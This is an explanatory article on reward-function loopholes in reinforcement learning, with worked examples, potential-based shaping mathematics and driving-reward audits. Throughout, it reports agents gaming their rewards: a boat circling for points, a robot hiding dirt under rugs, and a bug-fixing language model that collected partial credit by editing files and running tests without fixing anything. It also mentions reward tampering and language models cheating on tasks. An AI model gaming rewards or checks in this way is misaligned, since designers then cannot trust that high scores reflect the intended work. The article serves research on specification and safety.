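# Reward-function loopholes in reinforcement learning and why intended outcomes are hard to specify

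## Reward functions and what counts as a loophole

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The designer writes a formula that gives the program a number after each step, and training adjusts the program's behaviour to make the total as high as possible. The method has produced programs that beat the best human Go players and programs that control the plasma in fusion reactors. It has also produced many programs that collect a high total without doing what the designer wanted.

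The standard example comes from CoastRunners, a computer game about boat racing. Most players take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that the company's researchers trained to maximize the score, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. The program found an isolated lagoon where it could steer the boat in a large circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, returning each time just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It did not finish the race, but it scored on average 20% more than human players did.

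### From rewards to behaviour

The agent is the program that acts. At each moment it is in some state (in CoastRunners, roughly where the boats are and which targets are standing) and takes an action, such as turning left. The simulator, here the game itself, computes the next state from the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. Training changes only the policy. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

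The designer's part is the reward function. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write it as $R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$: it takes the state, the action and the state that follows, and gives back one number, the reward $r_t$. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t$$

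The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step after the first. At γ = 0.95, a reward of 10 that arrives on the eighth step adds 10 × 0.95⁷, or about 6.98, to the return. At γ = 1, the return is the sum of the rewards.

The simulator or the policy may be random, so the training objective is the expected return, the average of $G$ over the runs that a policy produces. Many learning algorithms alternate between estimating the current policy's expected return from experience and changing the policy to raise it. The designer's intentions affect these steps only through $R$. Knox and colleagues point out that a measure like expected return ranks all possible policies from worst to best, and that a perfect optimiser is only as good as that ranking.

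### True performance and the proxy reward

True performance is how well a policy does what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it as a formula. A reward function that only approximates true performance is a proxy reward. In CoastRunners, true performance was something like finishing the race quickly, and the proxy reward was the score.

In very small test worlds, a researcher can write both a reward and a formula for the intended behaviour. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) does this for a set of grid-based problems, each with a reward that the agent receives and a separate performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures the intended behaviour. Elsewhere, the second formula usually does not exist or is of little use for training. A sparse reward, given only at success or failure, can be accurate, but the agent can still learn nothing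 from it if it never succeeds by accident. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of the dungeon game NetHack, where winning is easy to detect but so rare that a reward for winning alone gives an agent no usable signal. Researchers therefore commonly train on the game's score, a dense reward that gives feedback for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. Designers can also keep the reward for the outcome and add others that guide learning towards it, which is called reward shaping. Either way, what training maximises now differs from what the designer wants.

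In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) uses a small example to quantify that gap. A simulated robot moves on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty and one holding a disposal bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin, one unit at a time, or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward is the number of cells that a cheap sensor does not read as dirty, with a maximum of 24. True performance is the number of deliveries to the bin, with a maximum of four.

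Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts, for 40 steps each. The policy that hid dirt under rugs averaged 24.0 on the proxy and made no deliveries. The policy that carried dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 on the proxy and 3.6 deliveries, so the two look nearly the same if judged only by the sensor's count. Osei then trained an agent on the sensor's count, with some extra guidance on where to move, on a single fixed layout. It ended with a proxy reward of 23 and no deliveries. A cell stops reading as dirty as soon as the robot covers the dirt or picks it up, so delivering a load does not raise the sensor's count. Delivery helps the proxy reward only by freeing the robot to pick up the next piece, which it doesn't need to do if it can hide the dirt under a rug.

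A loophole is a way to earn high return with low true performance. Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, is the behaviour of an agent that uses one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes it similarly, as doing well by the proxy reward and poorly by the true one. "High" and "low" are imprecise, but this informal definition is enough to classify most cases. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. Because a loophole produces high return, a designer also needs validation, meaning checks beyond the return that show whether a policy does the intended task.

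### Why the formula alone is not enough

The loophole in the boat race depends on two facts about the game that are not in the scoring rule: targets come back after a hit, and three of them stand where a boat can circle past them indefinitely. Without those facts, awarding points for hitting targets looks harmless, because the targets lie along the route and a boat that has hit many of them has presumably travelled far. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to go in circles if the targets had stood in slightly different places, or if the course had had no lagoon. This is a judgement, not an experimental result, but it is hard to disagree with, and the same scoring rule might have produced a good racer on another map.

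Some flaws are visible in the reward formula itself. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a survey of such cases from the AI company DeepMind, describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the block upside down, which raised that face without any stacking. A careful colleague might have caught this flaw by reading the formula, but nobody could have caught the lagoon loophole that way.

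For this reason Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly, to include the training environment as well as the reward. The designer can often close a loophole by changing either one. In CoastRunners, for example, the designer could reward finishing the race or stop the targets from reappearing. Errors in a simulator's physics can open loopholes even when the reward is sensible. Dharna and colleagues sort their cases by whether the reward or the environment needs fixing, and they concede that the boundary is fuzzy.

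### Loophole or poor training?

An agent that does the wrong thing may have found a loophole, or it may simply have learned badly. The two can look identical from the outside. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a paper about a teaching tool for reinforcement learning, gives an example in which readers can check every number by hand.

The world is a grid of five cells by five. The agent starts in one corner and the goal, worth +10, is in the opposite corner, eight steps away. Two cells are pits. Reaching the goal or a pit ends the run, and every other step costs 0.1. By default a pit pays −10, but students can edit the value. Suppose a student changes it to $R$. The nearest pit is four steps from the start, so with γ = 0.95 the two candidate routes are worth:

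$$G_{\text{goal}} = -0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + \dots + 0.95^6) + 10 \times 0.95^7 \approx 6.38$$

$$G_{\text{pit}} = -0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2) + R \times 0.95^3 \approx 0.857R - 0.285$$

They are equal at $R$ = 7.774. The best policy is to walk to the goal when $R$ is lower than that and into the pit when it is higher. Jueng trained agents with Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated return for every action in every cell and corrects the estimates after each step. The agents explored by taking a random action 30% of the time.

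| Pit reward | Return, nearest pit | Return, goal | Best policy ends at | Trained agent ended at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 (default) | −8.86 | 6.38 | goal | goal |
| +5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | goal | pit, in 10 of 10 training runs |
| +20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | pit | pit, in 10 of 10 training runs |

At +20 the student has created a loophole, because falling into a pit earns the agent the highest return under the reward as written, and more training won't change that. At +5 the agent also falls into the pit every time, but its return is 4.00 when 6.38 was available. The pit is close and ends the run, so the agent keeps falling in before it finds the goal, and the estimates in its table never reflect what the goal is worth. Jueng calls this an exploration failure and admits to first misreading it as reward hacking.

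Changing the reward to +5 still caused the failure, since the same algorithm finds the goal under the default reward. The change made the goal harder to discover, though reaching it remained the best outcome. A designer could therefore keep the +5 reward and make the agent explore more, whereas at +20 only a change to the task will help.

The threshold also depends on the discount factor. With γ = 1, the goal route is worth 9.3 and the pit route is worth $R$ − 0.3, so the threshold rises to 9.6. A pit reward of 9 is therefore a loophole at γ = 0.95 but not at γ = 1, even though the reward function is the same.

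Jueng could compute the best policy exactly because the grid has only 25 cells, but nobody can do this for most tasks. Knox and colleagues suggest a rougher test that needs only two trajectories. It compares a run that contains the unwanted behaviour with a version altered as little as possible to remove it. If the run with the unwanted behaviour has the higher estimated return, there is probably a loophole. CoastRunners clearly fails this test, since OpenAI reports that circling in the lagoon scored higher than any normal completion of the course could. An agent can also exploit a loophole and still fall short of the maximum reward. Osei's cleaning robot hid dirt, which the proxy reward permits, but earned one less than the 24 that thorough hiding would have earned.

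Two other failures are easy to confuse with exploiting a loophole. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes its reward, for example by changing the code or the memory that holds the value. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes this from exploiting a badly written reward. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct but the agent still learns the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of an agent that learns to fetch a coin from a fixed place and, when the coin is moved, still navigates skilfully to the old place.

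### Where the terms come from

The underlying idea predates the field's interest in it. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a regularity in the data tends to break down once people use it to control the outcome. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes this remark and notes how far later writers have widened it. In the popular version, when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. OpenAI's researchers relied on such a regularity when they assumed that boats with high scores would also finish.

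Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) popularised the term "reward hacking" in AI safety with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which listed it among five practical research problems. They used the term for cases where an easy solution formally maximises the objective but perverts what the designer intended. Many of their examples involve an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might close its eyes, or cover the mess with something opaque, as Osei's robot later did. If it is rewarded for the amount of bleach it uses, because bleach use normally tracks cleaning, it might pour the bleach down the drain. They also considered the objection that each bad reward is one designer's mistake and the cure is to be more careful. They replied that the same causes recur in unrelated tasks. For example, a robot can only check that an office is clean through imperfect sensors,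 however competent its designer.

Their definition included agents that tamper with their own reward signal, which they also called wireheading. "Specification gaming" became the other common name. Krakovna and colleagues define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and by 2020 they had collected around 60 examples. More recently, people have used "reward hacking" for language models that cheat on a task described to them in words. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* objects that a model can do this even if no faulty reward taught it to, and proposes keeping the term for the exploitation of a misspecified training reward.

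Knox and colleagues dislike both names because they think the names "implicitly and unfairly blame the agent" for correctly optimising a flawed objective. They are right about the blame, since the agent in Jueng's +20 grid did as well as any agent could under its reward, and whoever wrote the +20 made the error. Krakovna and colleagues use one of the disputed names in their title, but they also place the fault in the specification and not in the learning algorithm. Knox and colleagues suggest the everyday word "loophole", which puts the defect in the rule. They add that in many of the catastrophic examples the agent literally moves in a loop, collecting the same reward on every lap.

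## Rewards for progress that can be collected again and again

The boat in CoastRunners could keep collecting points because the game rewarded it for hitting targets, which was a sign of progress, and did so again each time the targets reappeared. Designers add such rewards because an agent may never receive a sparse reward. If no run succeeds, every run has the same return, which gives no basis for reinforcing one behaviour over another.

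*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on training language models by reinforcement learning, describes a model with 14 billion parameters that was trained to fix software bugs. At first it earned a reward only for success. The training method compared the model's attempts in groups, so a group in which every attempt failed provided no training signal. The trainers then added partial credit for editing a file, running the tests and producing a set of changes. Scores within a group now differed, so training could continue, but the model just made more edits and ran more tests, and still fixed nothing. The partial credit rewarded actions that the model could easily take without repairing anything. The bugs were also too hard for this model, so better-chosen credit might not have helped either.

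In NetHack, too, an agent can raise its score, a proxy for winning, without getting closer to winning. Winning, which players call Ascension, means fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning to the surface. Dharna and colleagues report that in the NetHack Challenge, a 2021 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there instead of going deeper. The organisers put the best median score at about 5,000, several orders of magnitude below the score of a typical human Ascension.

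Hand-written programs did this too in the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge. According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), the top agents were all hand-written, and the winner stayed on the first level until its character reached experience level 8, then descended quickly. Some of that is sensible preparation, since a stronger character has a better chance on lower levels. But *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022) faults many of the teams for pursuing score at the expense of progress. They could see that the score was a proxy, but they optimised it because the contest measured it. The paper suggests that a future contest might record achievements as checkpoints instead.

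### When the hint pays better than the goal

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of battles from the video game StarCraft II in which a separate agent controls each unit of an army. Its designers rewarded agents for reducing enemies' hit points or shield points. Units of one race, the Protoss, regain their shields over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to spare Protoss units they could have destroyed, let the shields recover and then shoot them down again. The agents could keep earning reward from a unit this way for as long as the battle lasted, provided they didn't kill it.

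Two older cases have the same structure. In one, a soccer robot earned a reward for touching the ball. As *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) recounts, it learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate, because each new contact paid again. The other comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where a simulated bicycle had to keep its balance and ride to a goal. The two researchers rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning reward on the part of each lap that headed the right way and losing nothing on the rest. (Later retellings sometimes put the circles near the goal, or blame a reward for balancing.)

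Agents can exploit a reward for progress even when it is small. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020) describes agents for a team game on skates, which received a reward of 2 for each point scored and 0.05, or a multiple of it, for passing a checkpoint. The developers also wanted the agents to skate on the walls, so they added a reward of up to 0.003 for the ball carrier when it was high on a wall. It would take 667 of the largest wall rewards to match the reward for one point. The agents nevertheless stopped playing and skated on the walls, where the reward was immediate.

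A designer can also reward novelty to encourage exploration. Peter Whidden's agent for the game Pokémon Red saved shrunken screenshots and earned a reward whenever the current screen had no close match among them. The agent left the first room quickly, but then stopped in a part of the starting town where animated water, flowers and people walking about kept combining at random into screens that counted as new. Whidden raised the threshold for novelty, and the agent went on to explore the map. Dharna and colleagues consider another fix, giving the agent a description of the scene instead of its pixels, but they warn that it may then find another endless source of novelty in the descriptions.

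### The arithmetic of a loop

Suppose an agent stands five steps from a goal worth 10. Each step towards the goal pays 1, steps away cost nothing, and γ = 0.99. If the agent walks straight to the goal, its return is

$$G_{\text{goal}} = (1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^3 + 0.99^4) + 10 \times 0.99^4 \approx 4.90 + 9.61 = 14.51$$

If it steps forward and back for ever, it earns 1 on every second step:

$$G_{\text{loop}} = 1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 50.25$$

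The designer would have to raise the goal reward to about 49 to make finishing the best policy. At γ = 0.999 the required reward is about 499, and without discounting no finite goal reward is enough.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes the general conditions for this failure. The agent cannot reach the valuable outcome often, but it can repeat or prolong a useful step on the way there. The paper's example has three states, and a policy's score is its average reward per step. The agent waits in a common state with a reward of 0, passes through a means state with a reward of −1, reaches an end state with a reward of $M$, and then returns to the common state.

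If $M$ = 100 and the agent has a 1% chance per step of leaving the common state, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. If the designer credits the means with 5, a twentieth of what the end is worth, staying at the means forever appears to earn 5 per step, while the full cycle appears to earn 105/102, or about 1.03. The best policy under this reward actually loses 1 per step, the worst possible result. In this example, crediting a sensible intermediate step makes the agent work less like a person would.

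Rewarding each achievement only once would remove the loop. In the five-step example, stepping back and forth would then earn a total of 1. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested a one-time reward in a simulated hunting task and found that it helped agents cover the grid during training, whereas a reward based on distance left them stuck in corners. But one agent trained with the one-time reward did not learn the purpose of the axe it needed, even though it had no loop to exploit. It picked up the axe and then did nothing.

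### Charging for steps back

Since the bicycle could ride away from the goal for free, an obvious repair is to charge for it. If each step away costs 1 in the five-step example, the loop's return falls from 50.25 to about 0.50. What remains is there because the charge always comes one step after the payment and is discounted a little more. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the exact version of this repair. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state, usually higher for states closer to success. The agent then receives, on top of the original reward,

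$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s$ is the state before the action $a$ and $s'$ is the state after it. Over a run that visits $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the discounted sum of these payments is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\,\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\,\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

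Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and the sum telescopes. The total is $-\Phi(s_0)$ if the run ends in a state with zero potential. It is also $-\Phi(s_0)$ if the run never ends and Φ is bounded, because $\gamma^T$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. The agent cannot affect this total, because it depends only on the starting state.

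In the example, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal. The first step forward, from distance 5 to distance 4, gives a reward of 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04. Stepping back gives 0.99 × (−5) + 4 = −0.95. The discounted total for one round trip is therefore 1.04 − 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.0995, and repeating the trip forever gives 0.0995 / 0.0199 = 5. The five steps of the direct route give 1.04, 1.03, 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00, and their discounted sum is also 5.

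| Behaviour | Goal reward only | With 1 per step forward | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 9.61 | 14.51 | 14.61 |
| Step forward and back for ever | 0 | 50.25 | 5.00 |
| Stand still for ever | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |

Shaping now adds 5 to every row, so the rows differ only in the goal reward. The same idea would apply to the older cases. If a soccer robot's potential is higher while it touches the ball, it gains reward when it makes contact and loses the same amount when it lets go. In StarCraft, if the potential were the negative of the enemy's remaining hit points and shields, the agents would be penalized for every point they allowed to regrow.

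### What the theorem requires and what it leaves open

Ng and colleagues proved that the original task and the shaped task have the same optimal policies, whatever the potential. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on their paper, Klassen (2016) adds that shaping changes the value of every policy from a state $s$ by the same amount, −Φ(s), so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal. When γ = 1, the proof also requires that every policy eventually ends the run.

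If runs can end, every terminal state must have a potential of zero. Suppose the designer forgets this rule and sets Φ to 10 minus the distance to the goal. The agent starts at distance 5, and there is a pit one step away at distance 4. Falling into the pit earns 0.99 × 6 − 5 = 0.94 from shaping, while wandering forever earns −5. The original reward gives 0 for both, but with shaping, an agent that has not found the goal can earn more by ending the run in the pit. If the pit's potential is set to zero, both earn −5.

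Only potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged when the designer knows nothing about how the environment behaves or what it rewards. Parr (2024) explains in *Shaping* that any other kind of bonus changes the best policy in at least one environment. Such a bonus may well be harmless in a particular task, but the designer would have to check.

Under the theorem, shaping also preserves any unwanted behaviour that the original reward favours. If the reward in CoastRunners is the score, adding a potential based on progress along the course leaves circling in the lagoon as good a policy as before. A novelty bonus like Whidden's does not fit the formula, because the bonus for a screen depends on what the agent has already seen. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* extends the method to bonuses of that kind.

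The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), Wiewiora proved that some learning algorithms make the same updates whether they receive potential-based rewards or start their table of estimated returns from the values of Φ. This kind of shaping is therefore an initial guess at how good each state is. A perfect guess would give every good step a reward of exactly 0 and every mistake a negative reward, so the agent could identify the right action immediately, but a designer who had that guess would already have solved the task. A poor guess leads the agent to explore the wrong places, and the agent then has to unlearn it from experience.

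### An unchanged optimum and failed training

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much the choice of guess matters. Their agent had to cross a nine-by-nine grid from one corner to the other, seeing only a small patch around itself. A wall or line of lava with a single opening blocked the way, and stepping into lava ended the attempt with no reward. Reaching the goal earned a reward of slightly less than 1. They trained agents with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, under several reward functions and kept everything else the same. The experiment comprised 160 training runs, ten for each combination of reward function, task and view size.

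One potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal. Another was minus the length of the shortest path around the obstacles. As a control, they also paid a naive bonus for any reduction in straight-line distance and charged nothing for an increase. On the lava task with the larger view, the results were:

| Added reward | Final success rate | Runs that never learned | Early training episodes ending in lava |
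|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 1 of 10 | 22.5% |
| Straight-line potential | 61% | 3 of 10 | 53.3% |
| Shortest-path potential | 93% | 0 of 10 | 28.9% |
| Naive bonus | 0% | 10 of 10 | 7.7% |

The naive bonus also failed in all ten runs on the wall task. Going back and forth between two cells takes six actions, including turns, and yields up to 0.118 each time, for a discounted return of about 2.0. Going straight to the goal yields a lower return, even with the bonus included. The trained agents looped in almost every episode, which probably also explains why so few of them died.

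Both potentials have the same guarantee, but only the shortest-path one helped. Without shaping, the agents mostly failed because they never found the opening. The shortest path runs through the opening, whereas a straight line can point into the lava. The shortest-path potential's advantage over no shaping was barely significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). On the wall task with the larger view, agents succeeded almost every time without shaping, so neither potential could improve the results much.

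The early deaths follow from the zero-potential rule itself. In the five-step example, an agent that steps forward once and then falls into a pit gets 1.04 for the step and 4 for the fall, since the potential jumps from −4 to 0. Its discounted total is 1.04 + 0.99 × 4 = 5, as the theorem requires, and falling in is still not the best policy. But the reward for the fall is about four times the reward for a step towards the goal, and early in training the agent has not yet learned what it gives up by falling. Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted from this that shaping would increase deaths early on, and it did. Those deaths would matter for a robot that trains in the real world, even if its final policy were perfect.

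Another failure remains unexplained. On the wall task with the smaller view, every unshaped run learned, but three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential never did, and their agents went round in loops until time ran out. A potential that is negative everywhere gives a small reward for standing still (0.05 a step at distance 5 in the worked example), and in the failed runs an episode that timed out had a higher undiscounted total than one that reached the goal. This reward does not seem to fully explain the failures, because two of ten runs still failed after the researchers added a constant to the potential that turned the reward into a small penalty. They suspect either that an agent with so narrow a view cannot estimate its shaped return or that the automatic rescaling of rewards during training interferes, but they tested neither. The failure rates may not carry over to other settings,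 because they come from two small tasks and one configuration of one algorithm.

### Potentials from vision-language models

The shortest-path potential needed a map of every grid, and designers have nothing comparable for most tasks. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) obtains a potential from an AI model that takes in images and text. The method stores camera images from the agent's attempts, picks pairs at random, and asks the model which image in each pair is closer to a goal described in words. A smaller network learns to score single images so that the scores agree with those answers. The method then converts the scores to a range from 0 to 0.9, below the goal reward of 1, and uses them as Φ. It repeats this process as the agent reaches new situations.

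The answers were often wrong. On seven simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a window or a microwave, the models judged between 48% and 75% of pairs correctly. Always choosing the first image would have scored 49.5%. One of the two models chose the second image in at least 80% of comparisons. An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, gives such scores to the agent directly as rewards. When Müller and Kudenko added those rewards to the goal reward, they helped the agent on two of the five main tasks and hindered it on the other three. With the potential-based version, the agent learned faster than with the goal reward alone on all five. On the two remaining tasks, where the model's answers were no better than chance, the agent still did slightly better than without shaping.

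The original theorem doesn't quite cover this method because the potential keeps changing during training. Müller and Kudenko rely on a later proof that such changes preserve the optimal policies. How fast the shaping can change without destabilizing learning is still an open problem, according to Bahrpeyma's (2026) survey of shaping that changes over time, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

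Müller and Kudenko tested how much the answers matter by replacing the model with a simulated judge whose accuracy they could set. They trained 20 agents at each accuracy level on a door-opening task. Accuracy of 60% or more sped up learning. When every answer was wrong, the agents started more slowly than agents with no shaping, but they still learned the task and eventually overtook the unshaped agents. The guarantee explains why they could recover from bad advice, but not why they did better than agents that received none. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even misdirected shaping may make an agent explore more. If so, some of the benefit on the other tasks may also have little to do with whether the model's answers were correct, since its accuracy reached 60% on only three of the seven tasks.

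## Missing outcomes and wrong weights: the example of driving

A reward function can go wrong even if the agent can't collect any reward twice and the simulator has no faults. The designer may leave out an outcome that matters, so the agent's effect on it doesn't change the return. The designer may also give an outcome the wrong weight, so the agent gives up too much of one thing for another. Research on self-driving cars contains both errors, which are fairly easy to spot because people largely agree on what bad driving is.

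### Outcomes that are missing or counted twice

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a policy by self-play, with the same policy controlling all the moving cars in a simulated scene. Cars earned 0.25 for each waypoint on their route and lost reward for collisions, leaving the road and crossing red lights. The reward had no term for stop signs. When the researchers tested the policy in CARLA, a driving simulator, it ran many stop signs. They watched recordings of 117 violations. In 62%, there was no other vehicle at the intersection or none that the car had to deal with. In 24%, the car did stop for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In 14%, it drove on and created a dangerous situation.

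The policy had mostly learned to give way, because collisions reduced its reward, but it had no incentive to stop at an empty intersection. Amodei and colleagues had warned that leaving a variable out of an objective "implicitly expresses indifference" to it. Here the researchers made the omission deliberately. Their training map of Tartu, Estonia, did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs. Yield signs are much more common there, so the researchers treated all stop and yield lines as yield lines. This choice was reasonable for Tartu but unsuited to CARLA's benchmarks, which count every stop sign a car runs.

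A reward can also cover only part of an outcome. The red-light penalty applied when a car crossed a line on the map, but the line spanned only the lane entering the intersection. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected, the car avoided the penalty by driving around the line through the oncoming lane.

The opposite error is to count an outcome twice. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Both include the damage to the car, but neither can simply go, because only the first covers injuries and only the second covers ordinary wear. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) has a less obvious case. Its reward pays β<sub>d</sub> for each metre along the lane and also β<sub>s</sub>·v/v<sub>max</sub> at each step for speed. If a step lasts Δt seconds, a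 car that follows the lane covers $v_t\,\Delta t$ metres in it. Over a route of length $L$, the speed payments therefore add up to

$$\sum_t \beta_s\,\frac{v_t}{v_{\max}} = \frac{\beta_s}{v_{\max}\,\Delta t}\sum_t v_t\,\Delta t = \frac{\beta_s\,L}{v_{\max}\,\Delta t}$$

This total doesn't depend on the car's speed, because a faster car gets more reward per step but takes fewer steps. Without discounting, the speed term therefore rewards distance a second time. A designer who looks at each weight separately will underestimate the total reward for progress, and so overestimate the relative size of the crash penalty.

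### Eight checks and 19 papers

Knox and colleagues devised eight checks for judging reward functions independently of the algorithms that optimise them. Failing any of the first four reveals a fault in the reward function, while failing any of the last four is only a warning. The researchers applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find from the top robotics and machine-learning venues and some from respected venues on driving. They examined ten of the papers closely and wrote to the authors for missing details.

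| Check | What the designer looks for | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Terms that reward a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that they are harmless | 13 of 19, and arguably 2 more |
| Preference order | Two trajectories that people rank one way and the reward ranks the other | 7 of the 9 rewards that allow the test |
| Indifference point | A higher tolerance for risk than people have | All 9 |
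| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour that raises the return | No catastrophic case, one mild one |
| Missing outcomes | Something people care about that has no term | No count |
| Redundant terms | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Adjusting the reward until the agent behaves well | All 8 whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | A missing reward function, discount factor, time step or rule for ending a run | 9 of 10 |

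The shaping terms rewarded cars for behavior such as keeping to the middle of the lane, overtaking, steering straight or not changing lanes. These habits usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues closely examined ten papers, including eight of the 13 that used shaping. None of the eight separated its shaping from its reward for outcomes or discussed a guarantee like that of potential-based shaping. One reported that its racing cars did not take the best line, partly because the reward kept them near the middle of the track.

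A penalty for using fuel also discourages a car from accelerating out of danger, but Knox and colleagues argue that people really do want to save fuel. This defence depends on the penalty having the right weight, so that avoiding a collision far outweighs it and the agent saves fuel only when that is worth what it gives up. But people don't value being in the middle of the lane for its own sake, so whatever the agent gives up to stay there is a loss.

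### Crashing halfway or staying parked

To test the weights, Knox and colleagues compared a trajectory in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten closely examined papers (in the tenth, a collision seemed to be impossible), and in seven of those nine the crash had the higher return.

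In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a lecture on this work, Knox shows how easily a reward function can favor crashing over staying parked. A car that earns 1 for each of four steps of progress and then loses 1 for crashing has a return of 3, while a parked car has a return of 0.

The reward function that Dosovitskiy and colleagues published with CARLA in 2017 is an extreme case. It gives 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed. It subtracts 2 for moving fully into the other lane and 0.00002 for wrecking the car, if damage is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If a car drives 500 metres, reaches 60 km/h and then has a wreck in the wrong lane, its return is 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501. The penalty for the wreck equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. In a highway task from another paper, the penalty for a crash was 10, and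 a car at its top speed received 1 per step. At 30 steps per second, the rate Knox and colleagues assumed, the car made up that penalty in a third of a second.

| Task and route length | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA town, 1 km | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout, 125 m | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway, 1 km | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Intersection, 20 m | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
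| Streets with a crowd, 40 m | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

(For the crash in the crowd, Knox and colleagues print −515.71, but their formula gives about −2,342, which also matches their final result.)

Knox and colleagues had to assume some of the speeds and route lengths, but other plausible assumptions would not close most of the gaps. They did not discount returns, but doing so would not fix the seven failing rewards, because the crash comes last and would lose more of its weight than the progress before it. One of the seven, though, comes from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

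### How much risk a reward accepts

The intersection and crowd rewards rank the three outcomes correctly, but a correct ranking is not enough because a car that sets off may not arrive. In an example from Knox's lecture, the reward is 10 for arriving, 0 for parking and −50 for crashing. A policy that arrives on nine trips in ten and crashes on the other has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. This is higher than the return for parking, even though few people would accept a one-in-ten chance of crashing.

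Let A be the crash, B parking and C a safe arrival. Utility theory assumes that if C is better than B and B is better than A, there is some probability $p$ at which a rational agent is indifferent between two options: having B for certain, or a gamble that gives C with probability $p$ and A otherwise. For a reward function, this means

$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{G(B)-G(A)}{G(C)-G(A)}$$

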